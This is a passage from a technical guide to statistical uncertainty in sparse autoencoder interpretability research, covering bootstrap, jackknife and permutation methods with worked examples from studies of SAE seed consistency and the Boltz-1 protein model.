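where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_\alpha$ the point below which a proportion $\alpha$ of it lies. The bias correction $z_0$ comes from the share of resampled results that fall below the observed one, and is zero if that share is exactly half. The acceleration $a$ measures how fast the standard error changes as the true value changes. To estimate it, the researcher leaves out each observation in turn. If $\hat\theta_{(i)}$ is the result without observation $i$ and $\hat\theta_{(\cdot)}$ the average of those results, then

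$$a = \frac{\sum_i U_i^3}{6\left(\sum_i U_i^2\right)^{3/2}}, \qquad U_i = (n-1)\big(\hat\theta_{(\cdot)} - \hat\theta_{(i)}\big).$$

With $z_0$ and $a$ both zero, BCa reduces to the percentile interval.

BCa can shift the percentiles by a large amount. DiCiccio and Efron had two blood counts for each of 20 patients and wanted a 90% interval for the largest eigenvalue of the counts' covariance matrix, a measure of spread. They drew 2,000 resamples from a normal distribution fitted to the data. In 1,179 of them, the eigenvalue was below the observed one, which gave $z_0 = 0.226$. The value of $a$ was 0.105. BCa therefore used the 15.7th and 99.5th percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th. The resulting interval was 1.10 to 3.18, compared with 0.80 to 2.55 for the usual symmetric interval.

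However, BCa does not perform well in some situations either, according to *Some Notes Pertaining to Ch. 14 of E&T*, a set of university course notes on Efron and Tibshirani's book. It changes almost nothing on the scores of A and B, which have little skew or bias to correct ($a$ is about −0.002 and $z_0$ is close to zero).

The refinements help when the data are skewed and the sample is reasonably large. Hesterberg simulated intervals for the mean of a strongly skewed (exponential) population and counted how many observations each method needed for its error rate on each side to come within a tenth of the intended 2.5%. The bootstrap-t needed 101, the percentile interval 2,383 and the ordinary *t* interval 4,815. Researchers often have thousands of documents but rarely 100 training runs, so the refinements are more likely to help with intervals computed over documents.

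### Resampling whole documents

The choice of interval is separate from the choice of what to resample. For a claim about one trained SAE on new text, the safe unit to resample is the document, using the *cluster bootstrap*. The researcher draws documents with replacement, as many as the sample contains, and recalculates the score from all the tokens in the documents drawn. If a document is drawn twice, all its tokens count twice.

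Resampling single tokens instead would treat neighbouring tokens as independent. In the earlier example of a million tokens in 1,000 documents, the resulting standard error would be seven times too small. Keeping documents intact preserves the dependence between their tokens without requiring an estimate of the correlation. But the documents have to be independent of each other, so chapters of one book, or near-copies of one web page, belong in a single cluster. If the score requires fitting a classifier, the researcher should separate training documents from test documents before resampling. Otherwise, copies of one document can end up in both sets.

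A comparison of two SAEs on the same text should use the *paired* bootstrap, which scores both SAEs on the same documents in each resample and records the difference. If each SAE is resampled separately, one may get easier documents than the other, which adds noise that isn't in the real comparison. For example, A's best run and B's worst differ by 0.010. If they classify the same 10,000 documents, with one decision per document and a standard deviation of 0.45 per decision, independent resampling gives the difference a standard error of 0.45 × √2/100 = 0.0064 and a 95% interval of −0.002 to 0.022. If the correctness of the two SAEs' answers has a correlation of 0.8 across documents, paired resampling gives a standard error of 0.45 × √(2 × 0.2)/100 = 0.0028 and an interval of 0.004 to 0.016. This interval still treats the two trained SAEs as fixed, so it doesn't include variation between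 training runs.

Storing activations for millions of tokens and resampling them 10,000 times would be slow. Hesterberg describes a shortcut from Google, where one user's data may be spread across many machines. The number of times an observation appears in a resample approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so each machine draws a random weight for the user from that distribution. The machines use the user's cookie as the random seed, so they all generate the same weights. An SAE researcher could seed the weights with document identifiers instead. Each document would then have the same weights for both SAEs, which would make the comparison paired.

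### The Boltz-1 study

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the unit of resampling to suit each question. Boltz-1 is an open model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins from their chains of amino acids. Each position in a chain is called a *residue* and corresponds to a token. Jedryszek and Crook examined SAEs with 2,048 latents on 196,175 residues, and counted a latent as firing on a residue when its activation reached 60% of its maximum.

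One latent seemed to detect the HRD motif, a sequence of three amino acids (histidine, arginine, aspartate) found in many enzymes called kinases. About 53% of the histidines on which it fired belonged to the motif, compared with roughly 0.5% of all histidines, a 114-fold enrichment. Residues in one protein are not independent, so Jedryszek and Crook resampled whole proteins and obtained an interval of 68 to 178. For other questions they resampled latents, layers or concepts:

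| Question | Unit resampled | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more often does a latent fire on HRD histidines than on histidines generally? | Protein | 114 times | 68 to 178 |
| How much does screening out latents that other seeds do not reproduce cut the cost of finding interpretable ones? | Latent | 4.4 times | 2.2 to 8.5 |
| How much more often do reproducible latents match a known biological concept? | Layer | 1.97 times | 1.72 to 2.24 |
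| Do latents that match a concept better also reproduce better? | Concept, with all its layers | Correlation 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.59 |

The last row uses 735 latents, the best match for each of 35 concepts in each of 21 layers. A concept that is easy to detect in one layer is probably easy to detect in the next, so the effective sample size is closer to 35 than to 735.

Jedryszek and Crook also used paired resampling to compare how well two easily computed rankings put interpretable latents first, using 141 latents that a language model had judged. One ranked latents by how well they matched across seeds, the other by how consistently they fired on a single amino acid. They scored both rankings on the same resamples of latents. Average precision, which summarizes how early the interpretable latents appear, was 0.36 higher for the amino-acid ranking (interval 0.12 to 0.54). Its hit rate among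 the first 17 latents was 0.18 higher, but the interval of −0.06 to 0.41 includes zero.

All the intervals in the table are percentile intervals, and none comes from resampling training runs. The reproducibility scores depend on three particular seeds, and three other seeds might have given a different saving or a different correlation.

### Five runs are too few for the percentile interval

For B's lead of 0.009, the percentile interval from five runs per recipe is about 0.001 to 0.017. Zero lies outside, and a reader would conclude that B is the better recipe. Welch's *t* interval, which allows the two recipes to have different variances, uses the same ten numbers:

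$$\bar y_B - \bar y_A \;\pm\; t_\nu \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{5} + \frac{s_B^2}{5}}.$$

The square root is 0.0046. Welch's formula gives $\nu \approx 7.7$ degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 2.32. The interval is about −0.002 to 0.020, which includes zero.

Part of the disagreement arises because the bootstrap underestimates the variance. Five runs lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean, and the usual sample variance corrects for this by dividing the sum of squares by $n-1$. The bootstrap draws each of the five runs with probability 1/5, so its variance divides by $n$ instead. The bootstrap variance is therefore $(n-1)/n$, or 4/5, of the usual sample variance, and the bootstrap standard error is √0.8 ≈ 0.894 times the usual one.

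The rest comes from the tails. The average of five resampled runs is close to normally distributed, so the middle 95% extends about 1.96 standard errors each way. Unlike the *t* multiplier in Chanin's threshold, 1.96 makes no allowance for error in the standard error itself. The two corrections can be applied separately:

| Interval for B's lead | Standard error | Multiplier | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
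| Percentile bootstrap | 0.0041 | 1.96 | 0.0080 |
| Percentile bootstrap, variance corrected | 0.0046 | 1.96 | 0.0089 |
| Bootstrap standard error, *t* multiplier | 0.0041 | 2.32 | 0.0095 |
| Welch's *t* | 0.0046 | 2.32 | 0.0106 |

An interval excludes zero if its half-width is below 0.009. Correcting only the variance leaves the lower limit just above zero, but using only the *t* multiplier moves it below zero.

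If the scores of both recipes are normal with equal spread, an interval like the one in the first row misses the true difference about 12% of the time instead of 5%. The miss rate is higher for the mean of a single recipe. Hesterberg's table for five observations gives 7.7% on each side, or about 15% in all. BCa doesn't help, because it corrects neither problem. The shortfall grows quickly with fewer runs. Hesterberg describes a British survey of welfare cheating with two subjects in each stratum, for which the bootstrap standard error would have been too small by a factor of √(1/2). Two runs per recipe would produce the same error.

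Drawing four runs instead of five in each resample corrects the bootstrap's low variance. So does leaving out one run at random and drawing five from the remaining four, which Hesterberg calls the bootknife. His *expanded percentile interval* corrects both the variance and the tails by using more extreme percentiles. For the mean of five runs, these are the 0.1th and 99.9th instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. For B's lead, they would be roughly the 0.5th and 99.5th, giving almost the same result as Welch's *t* interval.

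The *t* interval is the better choice for the mean score of a handful of runs. It assumes that the runs are independent and their scores roughly normal, but Hesterberg found it more accurate than the percentile interval for samples of up to 34, even with exponential data, which are far from normal. Five runs are too few to check normality. If one training run in twenty collapses and scores far below the rest, five runs will usually include no such failure, and neither method can account for failures that are absent from the data. A researcher who has seen such failures in earlier work should report how often they occur.

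The bootstrap's shortfall shrinks as the number of units grows. By the same arithmetic, a percentile interval is about 8% too narrow with the 21 layers of the Boltz-1 study, and the error is negligible with 1,000 documents. Hesterberg writes that people have it "backward" when they think of the bootstrap for small samples and classical methods for large ones.

### Resampling runs and documents together

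Welch's interval covers new runs on the same test documents. Sellam and colleagues devised the *Multi-Bootstrap* to cover new documents as well. Each resample independently draws training runs and test documents, both with replacement. Every drawn run is scored on the same drawn documents, and the average score over those runs is one bootstrap result.

For the SAE recipes, imagine a table with a row for each test document and a column for each of the ten runs, containing 1 where a run's classifier was right and 0 where it was wrong. The procedure is:

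1. Draw five of A's columns and, independently, five of B's.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, and use the same rows for all ten columns.
3. Average the selected entries for each recipe and take the difference.
4. Repeat 10,000 times.

Suppose there are 5,000 documents. For each one, we compute the share of B's runs that classify it correctly minus the share of A's runs that do. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, documents contribute a standard error of 0.2/√5,000 = 0.0028. Resampled runs contribute 0.0041, as before. The combined standard error is approximately √(0.0041² + 0.0028²) = 0.0050, which gives an interval for B's lead of about −0.001 to 0.019.

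That interval includes zero, but it is still too narrow, because resampling documents as well doesn't correct for having only five runs. Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works as the numbers of runs and examples grow together, and their application had 25 runs of each kind. With five, a cautious alternative is to take the run contribution from Welch's formula, 0.0046, add the document contribution for a total of 0.0054, and use the multiplier of 2.32. This gives an interval of about −0.003 to 0.021.

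The same weakness affects bootstrap *p*-values. Sellam and colleagues compute a one-sided *p*-value as the fraction of resamples in which the supposedly better method does worse. If we resample only the runs of A and B, that fraction is about 0.013. Welch's test gives a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.043, about three times as large.

Some studies have another layer of repetition, such as evaluating each trained SAE with several evaluation seeds. Sellam and colleagues resample only the outer units and average over the inner repetitions in every resample, so five runs with three evaluations each still count as five runs.

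Runs can also be paired, which may make a comparison much more precise. In their study of gender bias in BERT, Sellam and colleagues compared each model before and after extra training. The bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the original models and from 0.0 to 0.4 after the extra training. These ranges overlapped, but bias fell in most individual models. Using the Multi-Bootstrap and resampling each original model together with its further-trained version, they estimated an average reduction of 0.162 (*p* = 0.001).

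The closest equivalent for SAEs is a recipe that continues training, prunes or otherwise modifies an SAE from the other recipe. Pairing is also reasonable when two recipes start from identical weights and see the same batches in the same order, for instance if only the sparsity penalty differs. Using the same seed number is a weaker reason to pair. An SAE with twice as many latents needs more random numbers, so seed 3 produces different initial weights at each size, and the runs may share only their batch order. Pairing such runs is valid but may not help. With few runs, it also raises the *t* multiplier, which is 2.78 for five pairs because they leave only four degrees of freedom.

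If a researcher ignores real pairs and resamples the recipes independently, the interval is usually too wide, since shared seeds tend to push both scores the same way. Pairing unrelated runs is a much worse mistake because it can make the interval far too narrow. All ten runs of A and B have different seeds, and the scores are listed in ascending order only for convenience. Pairing them in that order would give differences of 0.007, 0.009, 0.009, 0.009 and 0.011, and a paired *t* interval of 0.007 to 0.011, but nearly all of that precision would come from sorting the scores.

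### Latents that fire in a handful of documents

Thousands of documents can still be a small sample for one latent. If a latent fires in $m$ of $N$ documents, the probability that a resample contains none of them is

$$\left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^N \approx e^{-m},$$

which hardly depends on $N$. A latent that fires in one document vanishes from 37% of resamples. With three documents the figure is 5%, and with ten it is 0.005%.

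When a resample contains no documents on which the latent fires, the latent's firing rate is zero, but the share of its activations that fit a description is zero divided by zero. Software may drop that resample without warning, and the interval then covers only the cases in which the latent fired. Hesterberg describes the same problem in regression when a category has only five observations. A resample that loses all five causes a visible failure. He considers it worse when one or two remain, because the software then returns an unreliable estimate without warning. With five active documents, this happens in about 12% of resamples.

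A high enrichment can rest on very few observations, as it did for one of the Boltz-1 latents. Jedryszek and Crook considered a latent for judging only if it fired in at least ten proteins. The HRD latent met this requirement but fired on only 17 residues. When they removed every protein that had supplied an example of its activity, two firing residues remained, neither in the motif, and the enrichment fell from 114 to zero. Another rare latent had no firing residues left. They rightly treated both cases as untestable instead of counting them as failures. This check was not a bootstrap; it tested whether the descriptions held up on unused proteins.

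One remedy is to resample the active and inactive documents separately, so that every resample contains $m$ active ones. The score is then always defined, but the interval no longer reflects uncertainty about how often the latent fires. The bootstrap also underestimates variance when $m$ is small, as it does when there are few runs. With three active documents, the bootstrap standard error of an average over them is too small by a factor of √(2/3). Searching a larger corpus for more active documents is better if the budget allows.

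If a latent never fires in the sample, every resample gives a firing rate of zero, so the bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero whatever the resampling scheme. Calling the latent dead would be premature, because a latent that fires in 0.3% of documents has a 5% chance of not firing in any of 1,000 sampled documents.

The bootstrap fails for a maximum, such as a latent's largest activation. No resample can contain a value larger than the largest one observed, and about 63% of resamples include that value. A firing threshold such as 60% of the maximum would therefore stay the same or fall in every resample. It is safer to set the threshold once, on separate data, and hold it fixed while resampling.

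## Agreement between runs: scores that come from pairs

Five runs of recipe A yield ten agreement scores, one for each pair of runs, but the scores are not ten independent observations because the pairs share runs. Studies of how much SAEs depend on the seed rely on such scores, and their main reported numbers seem to contradict each other.

### Three pictures of seed dependence

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B and found that two seeds shared only 30% of their latents. They concluded that an SAE provides a useful decomposition rather than a list of the features a model uses. Song and colleagues responded that the right architecture and training choices can make SAEs highly consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent from one run reappears in another about 75% of the time on average.

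| Study | SAE | Runs | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward, 131,000 latents | 2 | Shared fraction, strict test | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feedforward, 32,000 latents | 2 | Shared fraction, strict test | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream, 16,000 latents, TopK | 3 | PW-MCC | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | The same with ReLU | 3 | PW-MCC | 0.47 |
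| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, 16,000 latents, TopK | 96 | Share with a decoder neighbour above 0.7 | 75% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the scores. The strict test requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the two matchings can agree on a partner even when neither cosine is high, so the cosine cutoff excludes more latents. Gerasimov and colleagues' test uses only the decoder, and PW-MCC is an average, so even a poorly matched pair with a cosine of 0.5 contributes to it.

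The choice of score can greatly change how much agreement is measured between runs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, computed several scores for the same five small SAEs. Only 1.1% of latents had a partner with a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more, but about 30% had a partner with an activation similarity that high.

The settings differ too. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with more active latents per token, and more overlap after longer training. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that raising $k$ from 32 to 80 in a TopK SAE reduced the share of stable latents, those that reappear in at least 95% of other runs, from 62% to 50%. Song and colleagues tried six values of $k$ on Pythia and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, $k = 20$, which was also the smallest. Their 0.82 therefore shows how much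 agreement an SAE can reach when its settings are chosen for it, while the 30% comes from a much larger SAE not tuned for agreement.

The studies also differ on which architecture is more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than ReLU SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2, where 81% of latents were stable in a ReLU SAE with about 62 active latents per token, against 52% in a TopK SAE with 64. The ReLU SAE reconstructed the activations less well, with an explained variance of 0.833 against 0.892. Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking on both language models they tested.

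One likely reason is that PW-MCC averages over every latent, and many latents in their ReLU SAE on Pythia were dead or rarely active and matched poorly. The ReLU SAE also scored best at the largest sparsity penalty they tried, so an even larger penalty might have raised its score. The three studies used different language models and scores, so they do not show which architecture is generally more reproducible.

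Low agreement does not necessarily mean a run has learned noise. Gerasimov and colleagues examined the latents that reappear in at most 5% of other runs. Together, these unstable latents occupy a smaller part of activation space than the stable ones, but it is much the same part in every run. To see how this could arise, they built artificial data from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each run divided the plane differently.

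Song and colleagues found a second mechanism in artificial data with 80 true directions and an SAE of 160 latents. The average match to the true directions was 0.95, but agreement between runs was 0.77, because several latents could represent one direction about equally well and different runs learned different ones. A score that compares latents one by one counts both cases as disagreement.

### Ten pairs from five runs

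Let $y_{ij}$ be the agreement between runs $i$ and $j$, and suppose recipe A's result is the average over all ten pairs of its five runs. If one run has an unlucky start, all four of its scores will tend to be low. Scores that share a run are therefore correlated, while scores with no run in common are independent.

An average of a symmetric function over all pairs is called a *U-statistic*. For $S$ independent runs, its variance is

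$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{2}{S(S-1)}\Big[\,2(S-2)\,c + v\,\Big],$$

where $v$ is the variance of one pair's score and $c$ the covariance of two scores that share a run. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) gives an equivalent formula. For five runs, it follows from counting. Ten scores can be combined two at a time in 45 ways, of which 30 share a run and 15 do not. The variance of the sum is $10v + 2 \times 30c$, and dividing by $10^2$ gives $0.1v + 0.6c$.

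Treating the ten scores as independent keeps only the first term. If $c = 0.4v$, the true variance is $0.34v$ instead of $0.1v$, so the naive standard error is too small by a factor of √3.4 ≈ 1.84. In practice the understatement is larger, because the researcher has to estimate $v$ from the same ten scores. Scores that share runs lie closer together than independent ones would, so their sample variance averages only $0.73v$, which raises the factor to about 2.15.

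The covariance cannot exceed $v/2$, which it reaches when each run simply adds its own amount to every pair it belongs to. At the other extreme, $c = 0$, the naive formula is correct. Unless $c$ is zero, training more runs makes the naive formula worse, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of runs. With $c = 0.4v$:

| Runs | Pairs | Worth this many independent pairs | Naive standard error too small by a factor of |
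|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 190 | 12.3 | 3.9 |
| 96 | 4,560 | 59.8 | 8.7 |

The last column assumes $v$ is known. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia and matched all 36 pairs, so the third row would apply to an average over their pairs if $c$ were $0.4v$.

The formula requires a symmetric score, such as PW-MCC. With a shared fraction based on nearest neighbours, the researcher should first average the two directions for each pair.

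### The jackknife: leaving out one run at a time

The *jackknife* estimates the variance without needing separate values for $v$ and $c$. The researcher leaves out one run, together with every pair it belongs to, and recalculates the average. After doing this for each run in turn, the researcher computes

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_J = \frac{S-1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\big(\bar y_{(i)} - \bar y_{(\cdot)}\big)^2,$$

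where $\bar y_{(i)}$ is the average without run $i$ and $\bar y_{(\cdot)}$ the mean of those $S$ averages. The factor $(S-1)/S$ is much larger than the $1/(S-1)$ of an ordinary variance because the leave-one-out averages have most of their pairs in common and so differ very little.

Suvorikova and colleagues published enough detail to do the calculation by hand. They trained five TopK SAEs with 64 latents each on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model for children's stories, and asked whether the SAEs agree less on stories about family than on stories about animals. Each latent carries a mass proportional to its average squared activation, and their score is the *transport cost* of moving one SAE's mass onto the other's. This cost is higher between latents with less similar activation patterns, so a higher score means less agreement.

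The average cost was 1.028 for animals and 1.054 for family. These are the differences between the two topics for each pair of seeds, in thousandths:

| | Seed 102 | Seed 103 | Seed 104 | Seed 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 101 | 17.2 | 23.9 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Seed 102 | | 28.1 | 34.4 | 24.4 |
| Seed 103 | | | 30.4 | 24.9 |
| Seed 104 | | | | 35.3 |

The mean is 26.4. All four differences involving seed 101 are below it, and three of the four involving seed 104 are above it, a pattern that covariance between pairs sharing a seed would produce. Leaving out one seed leaves six pairs, whose mean is 29.6 without seed 101, 26.6 without 102, 26.1 without 103, 23.6 without 104 and 26.1 without 105. The squared deviations of these five means from 26.4 add up to 18.3, so the jackknife variance is 0.8 × 18.3 = 14.6 and the standard error is 3.8.

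Treating the ten differences as independent would give a standard error of 1.8, less than half the jackknife standard error. With the *t* multiplier for five runs, 2.776, the jackknife interval is 26.4 ± 10.6, or about 0.016 to 0.037 in the original units.

The jackknife slightly overestimates the variance of a U-statistic on average. If $c = 0.4v$, the jackknife standard error from five runs is about 5% too large. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) gives an unbiased estimator of the variance that needs at least four runs. It takes the square of the overall mean and subtracts the average product of two scores that share no run. For the differences above, it gives a standard error of 3.5 and an estimate of $c$ that is about a third of $v$. This variance estimate can be negative in small samples, while the jackknife estimate cannot.

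*Jackknife Variance Estimation for Hájek-Dominated Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) justifies the jackknife, including versions that leave out several observations at a time, for U-statistics in the large-sample limit. Five runs are far from that limit. The *t* multiplier is a reasonable adjustment for so few runs, but it does not guarantee 95% coverage.

A researcher can compare agreement within recipe A to agreement within recipe B by jackknifing each recipe separately and combining the standard errors. Suppose A's ten pairs have a mean PW-MCC of 0.78 with a jackknife standard error of 0.012, and B's ten pairs have a mean of 0.81 with a standard error of 0.010. The difference is 0.03, and its standard error is √(0.012² + 0.010²) = 0.0156. With Welch's multiplier of 2.32, the interval is −0.006 to 0.066. Treating the twenty scores as independent could easily halve the standard error, and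 the interval would then exclude zero.

Song and colleagues write that, in their experience, two or three runs are enough for a stable estimate of the mean PW-MCC. That may be true of their recipes, but two or three runs are hardly enough to show it. Two runs give only one pair, so their variation can't be measured. Three runs give a jackknife estimate with two degrees of freedom, so a 95% confidence interval extends 4.30 standard errors on either side of the mean. For Gemma-2-2B, Song and colleagues averaged over two seeds and reported scores of 0.79 for TopK and 0.74 for JumpReLU, an architecture with a learned activation threshold for each latent. Those two scores alone cannot show whether the gap of 0.05 is larger than the variation between seeds.

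### One difference, three intervals

Suvorikova and colleagues calculated three 95% intervals for the difference between family and animals:

| Source of variation | SAEs | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 5, held fixed | 0.0264 | 0.0228 to 0.0300 |
| Seeds, by jackknife | 5 | 0.0264 | 0.0159 to 0.0369 |
| Documents and seeds | 20 | 0.0261 | 0.0217 to 0.0305 |

The first interval uses 768 story openings per topic and treats the trained SAEs as fixed. It accounts for all ten pairs being scored on the same documents. The second is almost three times as wide because its standard error is 0.0038, compared with 0.0018 for documents, and its *t* multiplier is larger. Neither of the first two intervals covers variation from both documents and seeds. Adding their variances and keeping the multiplier of 2.776 would give roughly 0.015 to 0.038 for five seeds.

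With 20 seeds, the standard error due to seeds fell to 0.0013, below that due to documents. Adding more stories would then improve the estimate more than adding runs, which would help only slightly. Going from 5 to 20 runs should roughly halve the seed standard error, to 0.0019, but it fell by two thirds, apparently because the first five runs varied more than is typical. Another five could just as well have varied less, and the large *t* multiplier allows for that.

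All three intervals exclude zero, so whichever one we use, we conclude that these SAEs agree less on family stories. But the result does not carry over to larger models. Suvorikova and colleagues trained ten SAEs with 3,072 latents on each of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M. When they included variation between seeds, the interval for the topic difference contained zero for all three models. For GPT-2 it was −0.0014 to 0.0035.

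For GPT-2 SAEs with 6,144 latents, the estimated difference is 0.0050, with an interval of 0.0033 to 0.0067, and it has the same sign in all ten pairs. The interval accounts only for variation across documents, and the researchers did not estimate seed variation at that size. The agreement among the ten pairs is also weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent results, since all the pairs come from the same five runs.

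Even the 20-seed interval applies only to new initial weights, because all the TinyStories-1M runs used the same training stories in the same batches.

### A bootstrap over runs has to leave out self-pairs

A researcher could also resample the runs with replacement, as in an ordinary bootstrap, and average the agreement over all pairs in each resample. Most resamples repeat at least one run, and pairing that run with its copy gives a similarity of exactly 1, which two independent runs would almost never reach.

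These self-pairs can badly distort the interval. In a resample of five runs, each of the ten pairs has a one-in-five chance of being a self-pair. If A's runs share 40% of their latents on average, the bootstrap distribution is centred on 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52. The number of self-pairs also varies between resamples, which would give the bootstrap a standard deviation of 0.076 even if all ten real pairs had the same score. With transport costs, self-pairs pull the average down instead of up. In the TinyStories-1M study, the transport cost is about 0.38 between an SAE and itself and about 1.03 between two different SAEs.

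The remedy is to drop the self-pairs and average the rest. Each pair of different runs still counts every time it occurs, so if run 1 appears twice and run 2 once, their score counts twice. On average, one resample in 625 contains the same run five times. It has no pairs of different runs to average, so the researcher draws again.

Dropping self-pairs centres the bootstrap properly, but its standard error is still too small. With five runs, if each run adds its own amount to its pairs, the bootstrap standard error is about 22% too small, compared with 11% for the mean of a score such as probing accuracy. Resamples differ less than they should because a run drawn several times loses the pairs between its copies. The jackknife avoids this and needs only five recalculations, so it is the better choice for a handful of runs.

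Resampling documents does not create self-pairs, because the runs stay fixed. The researcher only has to use the same documents for every pair within each resample. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that this *joint document bootstrap* gives valid intervals for all pairs at once as the number of documents grows.

### How often the document intervals succeed

A proof about large samples does not establish how many documents are enough. Suvorikova and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known true values. They drew 200 samples of each size and computed a set of 95% intervals for three matching fractions and one cost. The set contained all four true values in 94.5% of samples with 64 or 256 documents and 95.5% of samples with 1,024.

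They also treated their TinyStories documents as the whole population and repeatedly drew samples from it. Coverage ranged from 91.5% to 97.0%. The lowest figure was for the difference between topics with 768 documents. That figure comes from only 200 samples and has a 95% interval of 86.8% to 94.6%, so the true coverage there may be slightly low.

Rare documents with a large influence on the result are a much greater problem. In another artificial data set, one document in 200 belonged to such a type:

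| Documents in the sample | Coverage of the 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| 64 | 27.5% |
| 256 | 72.0% |
| 1,024 | 92.5% |
| 4,096 | 93.5% |

With 64 documents, 145 of the 200 samples contained none of the rare type, about as many as expected by chance, and the intervals failed in all 145.

A small example shows why the bootstrap cannot detect this problem. One SAE has a single latent, with activation 1 on every document. The other has two latents. The first also has activation 1 on every document, while the second has activation 21 on one document in 200 and 1 on the rest. Mass is proportional to average squared activation, which is 1 for the first of these two latents and 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 441 = 3.2 for the second. The single latent therefore sends 1/4.2, or 24%, of its mass to the first of the two. In a sample with none of the rare documents, the estimate is 50%. Every resample also gives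 50%, so the interval has zero width and lies 26 percentage points above the true value.

These experiments concern only documents. Nobody has yet run a comparable test of the jackknife over seeds on real SAEs, which would require many separate groups of five training runs. A researcher can at least look for influential documents by leaving out the few with the largest activations and checking how much the result changes, though this would not reveal a type of document that is missing from the sample.

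### How often one latent reappears

Averages over whole dictionaries hide large differences between latents. Song and colleagues matched two TopK SAEs on Pythia and grouped the pairs by how often they were active. The average cosine similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. A researcher who wants to use one latent will care more about whether that latent reappears than about the average.

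Gerasimov and colleagues choose one run as the *anchor*. For each of its latents, they count how many of the $N$ other runs contain a match. Given the anchor latent, the other runs are independent trials with the same probability $p$ of containing a match, so the count follows a binomial distribution with parameters $N$ and $p$.

The textbook standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$, is useless for a latent that reappears every time. With $\hat p = 1$ it is zero, however few runs there are. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval avoids this by asking which values of $p$ are compatible with the count. When all $N$ runs contain a match, its lower limit is the value at which that outcome would have a probability of only 2.5%:

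$$p^N = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/N}.$$

| Runs with a match | 95% interval for the probability of reappearing |
|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.16 to 1 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.40 to 1 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.83 to 1 |
| 95 of 95 | 0.96 to 1 |
| 0 of 4 | 0 to 0.60 |
| 0 of 95 | 0 to 0.04 |

With five runs of recipe A, a latent that appears in all five could still be missing from more than half of future runs, and one that appears in only one could reappear in more than half. Lim and colleagues called a latent stable if it had a match in both of two other runs. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.5 would pass that test a quarter of the time. For the lower confidence limit on this probability to reach 0.95, a latent has to reappear in 72 out of 72 other runs.

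The share of latents labelled stable also depends on how many runs a study has. Gerasimov and colleagues count a latent as stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs. A latent with a true probability of 0.9 of reappearing in any other run should fail this test, but it passes by chance 66% of the time with 4 other runs, 39% with 20 and 3% with 95. Two studies of the same training recipe could therefore report quite different shares of stable latents only because one trained more SAEs.

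Each of these intervals describes one latent of one anchor run. It indicates how likely new runs are to contain that latent, but not how reproducible the latents of another anchor would be. Even the average over all 16,384 latents of an anchor has this limitation. That average is the mean of 95 pair scores that all share the anchor, and its variance is

$$c + \frac{v-c}{95}.$$

Adding comparisons with the same anchor shrinks only the second term. With $c = 0.4v$, the mean of the 95 scores is about as precise as a mean over 2.5 independent pairs, whereas the mean over all 4,560 pairs among the 96 runs would be about as precise as one over 60. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the calculation with five different anchors and plotted the variation between them. Using every run as the anchor in turn would require no further training.

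## Permutation tests, and how many runs they need

The percentile bootstrap and Welch's *t* interval led to different conclusions about whether chance could explain B's lead of 0.009. A permutation test uses the same ten scores but doesn't require a standard error or assume that the scores are normally distributed. If the recipe has no effect on the scores, the labels A and B are arbitrary, and reassigning them at random should often produce a lead as large as 0.009.

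### Shuffling the labels

For two recipes with five runs each, the steps are:

1. Calculate the difference between the two mean scores.
2. Pool the ten scores and split them into two new groups of five, ignoring the original labels.
3. Calculate the difference between the means of the new groups.
4. Repeat for every possible split, and find the share of splits whose difference is at least as large as the original one, in either direction.

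That share is the two-sided *p*-value. There are 252 ways to choose which five scores to call B. The most extreme choice, the five highest scores, gives B a lead of 0.013. Twelve choices give B a lead of at least 0.009, and swapping the labels in those twelve gives another twelve in which A leads by at least 0.009. The *p*-value is therefore 24/252, or about 0.095.

Welch's test gives 0.085, so neither result is significant at the usual 5% level. The one-sided permutation test, which counts only leads for B, gives 0.048, close to Welch's 0.043 and far from the bootstrap's 0.013.

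Four of the 24 splits tie with the observed difference. Rounding error can make a computer store 0.009 slightly differently from one split to the next, so it may miss some of these ties and give a *p* of 0.087. Working in whole thousandths avoids the problem, as does counting differences that fall short of the observed one by no more than a tiny tolerance.

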